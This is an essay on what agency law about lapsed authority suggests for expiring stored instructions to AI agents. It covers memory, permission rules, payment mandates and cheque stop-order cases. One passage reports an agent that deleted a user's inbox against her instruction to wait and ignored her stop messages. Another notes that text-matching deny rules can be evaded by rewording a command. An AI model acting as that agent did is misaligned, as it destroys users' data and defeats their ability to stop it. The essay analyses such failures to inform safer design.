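# What the law on lapsed authority suggests about expiring instructions to AI agents

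## How AI agents store instructions and how the law ends an agent's authority

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as email, payments or code to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction from a person. Early chatbots lost everything when a conversation closed, but today's agents keep notes, rules and permissions and act on them weeks or months later, sometimes for a different person from the one who gave them. A stored instruction is an instruction, approval or prohibition that an agent keeps and applies in later sessions. It is stale if the circumstances or wishes behind it have changed but it is still on record.

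A person who acts for someone else, such as a company's buyer or a daughter who holds her father's power of attorney, relies on authority given earlier. Since then, whoever gave it may have died, fallen ill or changed their mind. The law of agency, which governs one party acting on behalf of another, has rules for when such authority ends. Makers of AI agents are now settling the same question through default settings, which sometimes set a limit of a fixed number of days but often set none.

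An invented example shows the difficulty. In January, Dana, a firm's finance manager, tells its AI agent to pay Acme's monthly invoice without asking whenever it is under $2,000, and never to pay Birch Ltd. Dana leaves on 30 June and Lee takes over. In August, new owners buy Acme, and its bank details change. On 15 September, an Acme invoice for $1,900 arrives.

The invoice fits the wording of Dana's permission, but Dana also left a prohibition. Payments can go out unchecked if a permission lasts too long or if a prohibition disappears too soon. Deleting old instructions would therefore make the agent more careful about Acme, which the permission covers, but less careful about Birch, which the prohibition covers.

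### The forms a stored instruction takes

The simplest way to store instructions for an agent is in a text file that it reads at the start of every session. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, in which a project's maintainers write build commands, tests and conventions. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can read that file and also has its own version, CLAUDE.md, for anything the user would otherwise have to explain again. The model receives these files as context and tries to follow them, but it isn't guaranteed to, and if two files conflict it may pick one arbitrarily.

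A memory entry is a note the agent writes for itself. Claude Code keeps notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections, project decisions and where to find things. An instruction such as "always use pnpm, not npm" goes into the same store. GitHub (2026) released a comparable memory for its coding assistant, Copilot, as a preview in January 2026. ChatGPT's memory draws on a wider range of sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

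Memory of this kind stores a person's instructions alongside the software's own inferences. *Agent memory*, a 2026 overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, treats this as a hazard because an agent's own observation can acquire more authority than it should. A user who picks Python for one prototype has not declared a permanent preference for it. Likewise, an agent that had only watched Dana approve four Acme invoices might write "Acme invoices are fine to pay", and by September that note could look much like Dana's actual instruction.

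Scheduled tasks run an instruction at set times or when a particular event occurs. Claude Code can re-run a prompt at set intervals. ChatGPT can also start a task when an email or Slack message arrives, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. An action that sends a message or changes outside data may need the user's approval, and the task then pauses until the user reviews it.

Saved approvals work differently, because software around the model enforces them regardless of the model's output. When Claude Code requests permission to run a command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", and Anthropic says the program then saves a rule for future sessions in that code repository. Users can also write rules that deny actions, and these always override rules that allow them, even more specific ones. A deny rule would therefore suit the ban on Birch. But the rules match text,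 so a rule against commands beginning "git push" does not stop the same command written with an extra option in the middle. A payment rule that worked the same way would miss Birch if it billed under another name.

The last form is credentials, which are the keys, accounts and signed records that lead someone else's system to accept what the agent does. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is a specification for purchases by AI agents. When the user will be absent, they approve and sign a set of constraints in advance. The agent later puts together a specific purchase and signs it with its own key, and the merchant and the payment provider use deterministic code to check the purchase against the constraints. AP2 calls these signed records "mandates". In law and banking, the word more broadly means a principal's standing authority for someone to act, such as a customer's authority for a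 bank to pay.

An agent may also have its own account. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* recommends that each agent identity have a human sponsor who is accountable for its access and for decisions about its life cycle.

### Which products keep a date, a name or an end

The table sets out what the makers' 2026 documentation describes.

| Stored form | Tie to a date | Tie to a person | Lapses by itself? |
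|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code instruction files | Only if the writer types one | Only if the writer types one | No |
| Claude Code memory notes | Time of last write | Local to one machine | No |
| Copilot shared project facts | Time since last use | Open to all who use the memory in that repository | Yes, after 28 days unused |
| Copilot personal preferences | Time since last use | The user who created them | Yes, after 28 days unused |
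| Claude Code session tasks | Time of creation | The session | Yes, after 7 days if recurring |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | The schedule | The account holder | Only with an end date or end condition; idle tasks may pause |
| Claude Code command approvals | None in the rule | None in the rule | No |
| AP2 advance mandates | Expiry time | Usually the user who signs | Yes, at the expiry time |
| Microsoft agent identities | Access can expire | A named sponsor | Sponsorship passes to the sponsor's manager |

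The date on a memory note can make an instruction look more recent than it is. Claude Code dates a note when the model writes it, so that the user and the model can see how current it is. But the model also shortens and merges its notes. If it tidied a January note in August, the note would carry an August date even though nobody had reconsidered the instruction. Anthropic also says that Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps the memory notes, so a note can remain after the conversation that would show who asked for it and why has been deleted.

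Instruction files offer even less. Claude Code lets users put a header on a rule file, but it reads only the field that limits the rule to certain file paths. It ignores every other field without showing an error, so a header reading "expires: 30 June" would do nothing. It also removes maintainers' block comments from CLAUDE.md before the text reaches the model. If the team keeps the file under version control, the change history will show who wrote a line and when, but someone has to check it.

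UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of 2026 course slides, describes what happens to an instruction that nobody revisits. A project needs a workaround, and AGENTS.md tells agents to use it. Someone later fixes the code but forgets to update the file, so the note misdirects every session after that. The slides advise deleting a note in the same change that makes it wrong, and removing notes about a task's status when the task ends. Anthropic offers a partial remedy, a command that makes Claude search the instruction files for outdated or conflicting content and propose edits. The command can detect a reference to a file that no longer exists, but Dana's departure would leave no such trace for it to find.

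GitHub has already changed its rule on expiry, the ending of an instruction by a date or period fixed in advance. At the January launch, every Copilot memory expired after 28 days. According to GitHub's current documentation, a memory is deleted after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates an entry and uses it. Copilot validates a fact about a project by checking the lines of code that the entry cites against the current version. A personal preference has no code to check, and Copilot "uses its best judgment". Dana's instructions are closer to personal preferences. A 28-day idle timer would also suit them badly. Acme bills monthly, so in most months the permission would expire just before the next invoice, and the ban on Birch would be gone by the end of February unless Birch sent a bill.

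OpenAI has tried revising memories instead of deleting them. In *Dreaming*, a 2026 post on ChatGPT's redesigned memory, it concedes that saved memories "tend to go stale over time". After a user's July trip to Singapore, for example, the new system changes the note that the user is going into a note that the user went. This works because the end of July is enough to show that the old note is out of date. The instruction "pay Acme if it is under $2,000" has no date, so the calendar can't show when it is out of date.

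The expiry periods follow no common principle, even within one product. In Claude Code, a recurring session task runs one final time seven days after its creation and then deletes itself. Anthropic says this limits how long "a forgotten loop can run". Permission to edit files in Claude Code ends with the session, but permission to run a shell command lasts "permanently per project directory and command", according to Anthropic's table. ChatGPT users can set a recurring task never to end. AP2 has the most reasoned rule, recommending the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, but a recurring task such as a monthly invoice has no finish.

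Products are better at recording whose account an instruction belongs to than who has the right to keep it in effect. Since May 2026, Copilot's prompt for saving a memory has told the user whether the entry will be private or visible to every contributor, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). When a ChatGPT user shares a scheduled task, the recipient gets a copy of the instructions without the creator's name, memories or credentials, and the copy runs with the recipient's permissions. Separating the instructions from the creator's access is sensible, but it depends on the recipient choosing to schedule the task, whereas Lee inherits an agent that is already running.

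Microsoft's tools come closest to that situation. If a sponsor leaves, its Entra ID system reassigns the agent to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that this transfer happens silently unless administrators set up the workflows it describes. Microsoft explains elsewhere that these workflows can email the manager and any co-sponsors about the change. Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, also lists new policies under which someone must periodically reconfirm an agent identity. All of these measures concern who answers for the agent's account, so a manager can accept the sponsorship without reading any of the instructions the last sponsor left.

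### Authority in the law of agency

In agency law, a principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that may instruct the agent. A legal agent is a person with legal authority to act for a principal. A third party is anyone who deals with the agent, such as a bank, a supplier or another AI agent. Lee, in the example, is a later principal, meaning someone who becomes entitled to direct an AI agent after another person gave it a stored instruction.

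The standard American statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its Restatements summarise US common law, the law courts build up case by case. Judges don't have to follow them but often do. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) calls the agency Restatement the most authoritative text in the field.

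A legal agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wishes it to act. Section 2.01 applies this test "at the time of taking action", which matters a great deal for stored instructions. Suppose an employer tells a buyer in March to order paper every month. In October the buyer needs a reasonable belief that the employer wants the October order. She will usually have one, because nothing has happened to disturb it, but the March instruction is evidence for that belief and does not replace it. The October order is still authorised if her belief is reasonable but mistaken, for example because the employer has privately decided to stop buying paper and given no sign of it.

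Apparent authority is the power to bind a principal that arises when the principal's own conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe the agent is authorised. If a firm introduces someone to a supplier as its purchasing manager, the supplier can generally hold the firm to an ordinary order, even if the firm had privately told the manager not to place it. The agent's own assurances are not enough, because the third party's belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. Apparent authority can also continue after actual authority ends.

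Current law does not treat an AI system as a legal agent. A comment in the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Agency doctrine is therefore a source of rules to borrow for AI agents, but it does not govern them directly.

### The six endings in section 3.06

Section 3.06 of the Restatement lists the ways in which a legal agent's actual authority may end:

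1. The agent dies or, if it is an organisation, ceases to exist or loses its powers.
2. The principal dies or, if it is an organisation, ceases to exist or loses its powers.
3. The principal loses capacity, meaning the legal ability to do the act in person.
4. The principal and the agent have agreed on an ending, or circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent.
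5. The principal revokes the authority by telling the agent, or the agent renounces it by telling the principal.
6. Circumstances that a statute specifies occur.

The fourth entry contains two different rules. If the parties agree an end date, nobody has to judge when the authority ends. Under the rule on changed circumstances, the agent has to work out, without being told, that the principal's wishes have probably changed.

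A principal can revoke an agent's authority before the agreed end date by deciding to end it and making that decision known to others. Under section 3.10, revocation is effective "notwithstanding any agreement between principal and agent". The main exception is a power given as security, which protects the interest of its holder or of someone else, such as a lender. A one-year appointment is therefore an upper limit, so the principal can end the authority in week three, even if doing so breaks a contract.

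The list of six does not include disuse, so Copilot's 28-day rule has no counterpart there, although a long silence could be one of the circumstances from which an agent should conclude that the authority has ended. The list also does not explicitly include the departure of the employee who gave the instruction.

### When authority ends, when the ending takes effect, and who pays

Suppose a shop owner dies on Monday. Her buyer orders stock for the shop on Wednesday and learns of the death on Friday. Whether the buyer "had authority" on Wednesday involves three questions, which the law answers separately.

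The owner's death ends the buyer's authority, but under section 3.07 that ending takes effect only when the buyer has notice of the death, so the buyer still had actual authority on Wednesday. Notice means knowing a fact, or having information from which the law treats a person as knowing it. An unread letter can be enough in some settings. The order therefore binds the owner's estate, which bears the loss if the shop is closing and nobody wants the stock.

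The gap between the event that ends an agent's authority and the loss of that authority depends on the kind of event. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Loss of capacity takes effect only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it, so a principal's temporary incapacity during a hospital stay does not suspend the agent's authority. An agreed end date normally leaves no gap, because the agent knew the date from the start. Changed circumstances leave little gap, because the test already depends on what the agent should have concluded. When the principal is a company that ceases to exist, section 3.07 has no notice condition and leaves any exceptions to other law, so an agent can lose its authority without knowing it.

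The same three questions apply to the Acme invoice. Dana's permission might have ended when she left on 30 June, in August with the sale or the new bank details, or not at all. If it did end, the agent may or may not have had notice. For example, the announcement of the sale might have been in a mailbox that the agent could search but had no reason to open. If the agent pays $1,900 that the firm no longer wanted to pay, or pays it into the wrong account, the loss could fall on the firm, Acme, a bank or the company that supplied the agent.

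## The view that instructions should end on a fixed date

If Dana's permission had an end date, the agent's software would only have to compare two dates to deal with the September invoice. It would not need a record that Dana had left or that Acme had new owners. The check works even if nobody notices a change or remembers the instruction. An end date also avoids the gap that can follow a death or a revocation.

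An expiry date also limits the harm from a forgotten permission. Suppose the firm has to renew the Acme permission at regular intervals, and whoever renews it would notice any change that made the payments unwanted. If the change is equally likely to come at any point in the period, it goes unnoticed for half the period on average and the whole period at worst. Acme sends one invoice a month, each under $2,000, so a twelve-month limit exposes the firm to about six unwanted payments on average and twelve at worst, or nearly $24,000. A three-month limit reduces the worst case to three payments, or nearly $6,000, but someone has to renew the permission four times a year. With no limit, the payments continue until someone happens to notice.

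The third argument is that people are more likely to notice a permission that has ended than one that is still in force. Without an end date, a permission continues until someone who wants it to stop remembers that it exists. If it expires instead, the person who wants it to continue must renew it, and usually has a reminder because a job they rely on has stopped. Lee may never think about a permission that Dana left in January, but Lee will hear from Acme if its invoice goes unpaid.

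### Time limits in payments, trusts and consumer data

A direct debit lets a biller collect money from a customer's account. In the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), the customer consents in advance by signing a mandate. The mandate expires 36 months after the last collection the biller initiated, according to *SEPA Direct Debit (SDD)*, a page from the European Payments Council, which runs the scheme. The biller must then cancel the mandate and cannot use it again, according to *Managing mandates*, a guide from the payments company GoCardless. A gym that has not charged a former member for three years would have to ask for a new signature. None of the sixteen major change requests in the European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit Core Scheme Rulebook Public Consultation on 2026 Change Requests* (2026) concerns this limit.

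UK banks apply a similar rule. Bacs, which runs the UK direct debit scheme, tells billers that banks keep an instruction on file for at least 24 months from its receipt or the last payment. After that, a bank may treat the instruction as dormant and remove it. A standing order, in which the customer fixes the payee, amount and timing, runs until the customer cancels it or until an end date the customer chose. In a direct debit the biller decides how much to collect and when, so an old instruction leaves the biller able to take money. Dana's permission is closer to a direct debit, because Acme decides what to bill, up to $2,000.

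Both direct debit limits, though, depend on how long an instruction has gone unused, not on how old it is. Any payment restarts the UK period, according to Access PaySuite's *Direct Debit rules*, a guide from a firm that collects payments for other organisations. The limits therefore end an instruction that nobody uses, but not one used every month against the customer's wishes. Acme bills monthly, so neither the 24-month nor the 36-month rule would ever have ended Dana's permission.

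An idle limit also has to be longer than the longest gap between legitimate uses. This became a problem for the UK banks during the Covid-19 pandemic, when billers gave customers payment holidays. Some billers worried that banks would treat the unused instructions as dormant and delete ones that people still wanted. Bacs (2020) responded by raising the minimum period to 24 months for everyone, at first as a temporary measure.

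Even a long time limit can surprise people if nobody warns them. One customer complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service after Halifax, a UK bank, cancelled the direct debit for his credit card. The card company had taken no payment since March 2021, and the customer said nobody had told him about dormancy when he set the debit up. The biller may not know either, since Access PaySuite says Bacs does not notify it when an instruction goes dormant. In New Zealand, where banking rules also set a 36-month limit, the tax office, Inland Revenue, admitted in *Direct debit mandates* that it had wrongly cancelled some mandates that taxpayers had used within that period. Letting a permission lapse is safer than leaving an old one in place only if the payment that gets missed is unimportant.

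English trust law limits one kind of authority purely by its age. A trustee manages property for the benefit of other people. Section 25 of the Trustee Act 1925, as rewritten by the Trustee Delegation Act 1999, lets a trustee delegate that work by power of attorney for twelve months or any shorter period the document sets. The period runs from the date the trustee signs unless the document gives another start date. The authority ends when the period does, however often the attorney has used it.

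The Law Gazette counted the twelve-month limit among several safeguards for beneficiaries. The limit makes sense because beneficiaries bear the consequences of the attorney's decisions but did not choose the attorney. Someone who grants an ordinary power of attorney mostly risks their own property, and such powers often have no time limit. Dana's permission looks more like the trustee's, since the money at risk belonged to the firm and Dana was only looking after it.

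The last legal example exists mostly on paper. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, finalised a rule on access to financial data. As the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* describes it, banks and other covered firms must make account data available to consumers and to third parties that consumers authorise, such as budgeting apps. An app may collect the data for at most one year after the consumer's latest authorisation, and then has to obtain a new one. (UK open banking has used a much shorter period, 90 days.)

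Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) reports that a federal court order was blocking the CFPB from enforcing the US rule when its first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed. By August the CFPB had sent a replacement proposal for White House review but had not published the text, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The one-year limit may not survive, so it is better evidence of what a regulator once thought sensible than of how such a limit works in practice.

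### Tokens, payment mandates and memory entries

Software has used short time limits for years. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to show that it may use an account. If a user lets an agent read their calendar, the calendar's provider typically issues a token under a standard called OAuth. The token may expire after about an hour, which limits how long someone who steals it can use it.

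The user's consent can outlast the one-hour access token. Many services also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user, so an agent can go on reading the calendar for months. The short limit reduces the damage from a stolen access token, but it does nothing about a user who has forgotten the agent is there. To end access in that case, the service would have to put a time limit on the refresh token or on the consent itself.

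Expiry fields in payment mandates go further, because the limit applies to the user's approval. If Dana had signed one of AP2's advance mandates for Acme's invoices, with an expiry date of 30 June, the September payment would have failed regardless of what the agent remembered or concluded. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the date, and a user who finds renewal annoying can pick one ten years away.

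Time limits on memory entries are weaker. Copilot's 28-day limit applies to unused entries, just as the banks' dormancy rules apply to unused direct debits. But a direct debit stays active because money moves or the biller sends the bank a message, whereas Copilot can restart the timer by using the entry itself. An agent that relies on a mistaken note may therefore keep it from expiring.

The expiry of a memory entry also removes only the text. The agent loses a reason to act but keeps its login to the firm's bank account, whereas an outside system would refuse an agent whose token had expired. The effect therefore depends on what the agent does when it finds no instruction. If it stops and asks, losing the permission causes a short delay. If it uses its own judgment, or finds a broader permission that seems to cover the case, the expiry may change nothing.

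### When a prohibition lapses

The main objection to expiry by date is that it ends prohibitions as well as permissions. The ban on Birch would expire without notice, just like the permission for Acme. American cheque law shows the results, because it has long put a time limit on a customer's order not to pay.

A cheque is a written instruction to a bank to pay someone. The customer can later tell the bank not to pay by giving it a stop-payment order. Under section 4-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that US states enact with small variations, a written stop order is effective for six months. An oral one lapses after 14 days unless the customer confirms it in writing. The customer can renew a written order repeatedly, for six months each time, but must do so before it expires. After that, "it is as though the order had never been given", according to the official comment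 that the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the Code.

Cheques also have a time limit, but a less strict one. Section 4-404 of the UCC, *Bank not obliged to pay check more than 6 months old*, lets a bank refuse an ordinary cheque after six months, but the bank may still pay it and charge the customer's account if it acts in good faith. The official comment gives the example of dividend cheques, where the bank may know that the company still wants its shareholders paid.

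So after six months the bank may still follow the instruction to pay, though it doesn't have to, while the instruction not to pay expires. A customer worried about an unwanted payment would want the instruction not to pay to outlast the instruction to pay.

Judge Rand (1998), in *Leibling, PC v. Mellon PSFS (NJ)*, applied these sections to a lawyer's mistake. In May 1995 Scott Leibling sent a client, Fredy Winda Ramos, a cheque for $8,483.06 from a settlement, then accidentally wrote her a second cheque for the same amount. He phoned Ramos to ask her to destroy the second cheque and phoned the bank to stop it. Ramos cashed it on 21 December 1996, about nineteen months after Leibling wrote it, and the bank paid.

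Judge Rand found that the bank was not liable. The stop order was oral, so it lapsed in mid-June 1995. A written order would have lasted only a few months longer, and Leibling would have had to renew it three times to block the cheque on the day Ramos cashed it.

In another case, *Hartford Accident & Indemnity Company v. First Pennsylvania Bank, N.A.*, the customer's side did put the order in writing, but it made no difference. The bank received the order in April 1984 and paid the cheque that December, about two months after the order had expired. A federal appeals court held that the bank had acted in good faith, which the Code then defined only as "honesty in fact". The bank had known that the cheque was stolen. Judge Mansmann agreed that the Code required the result but would have preferred a test of whether a bank had disregarded suspicious circumstances.

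The drafters let stop orders lapse to clear banks' records of old orders that nobody had revoked, according to an earlier official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. A customer might have found the lost cheque, or settled the dispute with the person it was made out to, and not thought to tell the bank. Outdated prohibitions accumulate and are a real problem.

The same comment rejects the reasoning of *Goldberg v. Manufacturers Trust Co.*, a 1951 New York case. The court held a bank liable for paying a 27-month-old cheque after the stop order expired, because the bank would have found the old order if it had checked its own records. In *Leibling*, Judge Rand also declined to impose a duty to make such checks. Banks process cheques by computer, and the judge quoted a treatise by Hawkland on the cost of having someone check the date on every one.

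Hawkland added that if someone at the bank does look at a stale cheque, for whatever reason, the bank cannot in good faith pay it without first consulting the customer. This condition matters more for AI agents than the rule does. An AI agent that handles invoices reads every one of them, so it is more like a clerk who has looked at the cheque. It can also search its old instructions in a few seconds, if the software has kept them. The cost argument that excused the bank in *Leibling* is therefore a poor excuse for an agent that pays Birch in August because a ban from January has expired.

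Customers tend to assume that banks check for old cheques. *Man put stop payment on a $5,700 check, but it was cashed* (Johnson, 2023) describes a Californian, Arnie Shatz, whose bank had told him that his stop order would last a year. Shatz thought that was long enough because he expected the bank to question a cheque more than a year old. The merchant cashed it nearly two years after the stop order, and the bank paid without asking him.

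Shatz's assumption was once reasonable. BankersOnline's *Check Paid on Old Stop Pay*, an answer to a banker's question, explains that the two six-month limits used to work together, because by the time a stop order expired, the cheque was stale too. But a stale date protects the customer only if the bank notices it. In a 2008 discussion of expired stop orders, the compliance specialist John Burnett pointed out that asking a bank to be sure of its customer's wishes "assumes that you even see the date when the decision is made". The law had let stop orders expire on the understanding that the cheque's age would then protect the customer, but automation later removed that protection.

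### An agent that lost its instruction to wait

Something similar apparently happened to an AI agent in February 2026, although no date was involved. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted on Willison's blog (2026). The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real one the agent started deleting emails.

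Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported for Fortune that the agent kept going after Yue sent it messages such as "Stop don't do anything", and that she had to run to the computer to stop it. By Goldman's account, the agent deleted the entire inbox.

Yue's explanation was compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can read at once. The real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the shortened version left out the instruction to wait. Compaction may not fully explain what happened. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but in a reply that Windows Central quoted in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said that she might have missed something and had not worked that part out yet.

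If the explanation is right, the agent lost the prohibition but kept the task and its access to the mail. A memory store that deletes entries at a certain age could produce the same combination more slowly. People find out that a permission has lapsed when work stops or the agent asks a question, but the first sign of a lapsed prohibition may be the act it was meant to prevent.

### Separate defaults for permissions and prohibitions

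Supporters of expiry have a good reply, which is that permissions can lapse on a fixed date while prohibitions stay until someone entitled to lift them does so. The legal examples support this split when sorted by who has to act to avoid a lapse.

| Authority or order | When the clock starts | Time limit | Who must act to keep it alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPA direct debit mandate | Last collection | 36 months | The biller, who wants to collect |
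| UK direct debit instruction | Receipt or last payment | At least 24 months | The biller, who wants to collect |
| English trustee's delegation | Signing, unless the document says otherwise | 12 months or less | The trustee, who wants to delegate |
| US data-access authorisation (not enforced) | Latest authorisation | One year or less | The app, which needs the data |
| US written stop-payment order | When the bank has it and can act on it | 6 months | The customer, who wants the bank not to pay |

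In the first four rows, the person who wants to use a power has to keep it in force. The stop order is the only case where the person who wants to prevent something has to do this. The cheque cases are therefore strong evidence against putting dates on prohibitions, but they do not count against putting dates on permissions.

Suppose Dana gave both instructions on 15 January and the firm's software ends every permission after six months. The Acme permission runs out on 15 July. When the $1,900 invoice arrives on 15 September, the agent asks Lee, who can then notice that the bank details are new and phone Acme. The Birch ban has no end date, so the agent still refuses to pay Birch.

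If the six-month limit applied to both instructions, Acme's invoice would still go to Lee, but the ban on Birch would have expired in July. Whether that causes harm depends on the agent's other permissions. If no other instruction covers Birch, the agent will ask Lee about a Birch invoice, as it does with Acme's. But if Dana had also given a general permission to pay routine bills under $500, and Lee had renewed it in July without knowing about Birch, the agent would pay a $400 Birch invoice without asking. Leibling's cheque caused harm in the same way, because it could still be paid after the order stopping it had expired.

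This suggests that a limit should last at least as long as every permission it restricts. That rule is more useful than "permissions lapse and prohibitions don't" because many instructions contain both a permission and a limit. For example, "Pay Acme without asking if it is under $2,000" gives a permission and sets a cap. If a memory system shortened this to "pay Acme without asking", the firm would be worse off than if the system had deleted the whole note. Yue's request also combined permission to look through the inbox with a ban on changing anything in it, and the agent seems to have continued with only the permission.

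One drawback of the split is that prohibitions without dates will accumulate, as the drafters of the UCC expected. Dana may have banned payments to Birch because of a dispute that the two firms settled in April. In that case Birch will probably complain that nobody has paid it, and Lee can lift the ban. Other stale prohibitions are harder to discover. If Dana had told the agent never to contact Birch, the firm might miss a cheaper quote every year without anyone knowing. A ban on restarting a particular server could be dangerous if the server fails at night after the reason for the ban has gone.

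A prohibition could have a review date instead of an end date. On that date the agent would ask whether the prohibition still holds, and keep obeying it until someone answers. A bank that worked this way would write to its customer before a stop order expired and keep refusing the cheque until the customer replied. Section 4-403 does not require this, and when banks processed millions of paper cheques, the expense would have been a fair objection. An agent can send the question for almost nothing, although the recipient still has to think about the answer.

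Permissions also need some warning before they expire. If an agent pays a firm's insurance premium, a permission that lapses without notice could leave the firm uninsured. The agent could ask a few weeks beforehand whether to renew the permission.

A fixed end date does not protect against a change that comes before it. If the firm's software ended permissions after a year instead of six months, Dana's would last until the following January. The sale of Acme and the new bank details would both come before then, and the agent would pay on 15 September.

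## The view that only events should end an instruction

An end date is a guess about when something will change. Dana's permission to pay Acme was as sound on 29 June, five months after Dana gave it, as it was on the first day. On this view, software should respond to Dana's departure, the sale and the new bank details, and ignore the date. When nothing has changed, an expiry date only interrupts work the firm still wants done.

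### Powers of attorney that do not go stale

A power of attorney is a document in which a principal authorises a legal agent to act for them, often over money and property. The strongest legal support for ending authority by event is section 110 of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute for US states to enact. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers that drafts such statutes, wrote the act.

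Section 110(a) lists the events that end the power itself:

- The principal dies.
- The principal becomes incapacitated, if the power is not "durable", meaning able to survive incapacity.
- The principal revokes the power.
- The document's own terms end it.
- The legal agent has accomplished the purpose of the power.
- The legal agent dies, becomes incapacitated, resigns or loses authority by revocation, and the document provides for nobody else to act.

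Under Section 110(b), a legal agent's authority ends when the principal revokes it, when the agent dies, becomes incapacitated or resigns, when someone files a case to end the agent's marriage to the principal, or when the power itself ends. This list is separate from the list of events that end the power because a power can continue after its first agent's authority ends. If a father names his daughter as agent and his son as her successor, the son can take over when the daughter resigns.

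Under section 110(c), the legal agent can keep using the authority however long ago the principal signed the document, unless the document provides otherwise, for example by setting an end date. According to the official comment, a power under the Act does not become "stale". Unlike section 3.06 of the Restatement, neither list includes changed circumstances, but common-law rules still apply where the Act does not displace them.

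Powers under the Act are durable unless they expressly provide otherwise. NCCUSL's earlier model statute had the opposite default, so a power ended on incapacity unless the document said it would continue. The drafters reversed this because they assumed most principals want a durable power as a hedge against guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to run a person's affairs.

The same reasoning counts heavily against time limits. Suppose a woman of 70 gives her son power of attorney and develops dementia at 82. If the power lapsed every year unless she renewed it, it would end once she could no longer renew it, which is when her son would most need it. The case for expiry dates depends on somebody being available to renew. The Act's definition of incapacity also covers people who are missing, in prison or stuck abroad, and an AI agent couldn't rely on any of them to answer a renewal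 request either. A sole trader who fell into a coma would want the agent to keep paying the insurance.

A principal who can't renew a power can't supervise or revoke it either. The drafters knew this, so the Act imposes minimum duties on the legal agent and lists the people who may ask a court to review what the agent has done. A firm that copied only section 110(c) into its software would have instructions that last indefinitely, without the duties and outside review that make indefinite powers tolerable in law.

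### Why filing for divorce ends a spouse's authority

Before the Act was drafted, a related editorial board surveyed lawyers and received 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. More than 70% agreed that a statute should end a spouse's authority when the marriage ends in divorce or annulment. The Act goes further and ends that authority when either spouse files for divorce or annulment because, according to the comment, filing may leave the principal especially exposed to a spouse who acts out of self-interest.

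Ending the authority at filing will sometimes be a mistake. The comment mentions couples who divorce because one of them has a catastrophic illness and needs public benefits. They may still want the healthy spouse in charge, so the document can override the rule. The drafters chose a warning sign with a definite date, and accepted some false alarms, rather than ask banks or spouses to judge when a marriage had broken down.

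Acme's new bank details are a similar warning sign. Suppliers change banks for ordinary reasons, but many invoice frauds also involve a request to pay into a new account. So somebody should check the new details before the next payment, though the change doesn't show that the firm wants to stop paying Acme.

### When a later instruction conflicts with an earlier one

Under Section 110(f), a second power of attorney does not revoke the first unless it expressly revokes that power or all other powers. The comment describes a principal who has given one legal agent broad authority, including over real estate, and later authorises someone else to sign the closing documents for a property in another town. If inconsistency were enough to revoke an earlier power, this narrow authorisation could accidentally cancel the broad one.

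The rule can preserve authority that someone meant to end. If a man signs a new power of attorney for his daughter, intending her to replace his son, but omits the revocation clause, both of them have authority.

In many memory systems for AI agents, the newest entry instead overrides older ones. *Mem0 Migration*, a guide from the agent-memory company Zep, explains that Zep records when each fact became valid and invalid, so that users see "the latest truth". MemoryPlugin's *Updates and Conflicts* describes the method in Graphiti, Zep's open-source software. A language model decides whether a new fact contradicts an old one, and if it does, ordinary code marks the old fact as invalid from the date the new one became valid. This works well for facts that can have only one current value, such as the city where a user lives.

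Instructions are harder. Suppose that in March Dana tells the agent to pay every invoice for the warehouse move without asking, and one of them comes from Birch. If the newest entry takes priority, the agent may pay Birch, even though Dana had probably forgotten the ban or didn't know that Birch was involved. Section 110(f) would keep the ban. Now suppose that Dana's message in March is "show me Acme's invoices before you pay them". Dana obviously means this to replace the January permission, but never uses the word "revoke". A strict copy of section 110(f) would leave both instructions in force, and the agent could still pay under the older one.

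The two rules can be combined. A later restriction should take effect at once, as it does when the newest entry wins. Following section 110(f), a later permission should not lift an earlier restriction unless it mentions that restriction. The agent then refuses to pay Birch and shows Dana the Acme invoices, which is the right result in both cases.

Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes the company's move away from overwriting memories. Mem0's older software used a language model to update or delete existing memories when new information arrived, which sometimes erased things that mattered later. The new version only adds memories. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it stores both facts and relies on search to rank the current one higher. Mem0 also ranks idle memories lower over time, so age still has some influence.

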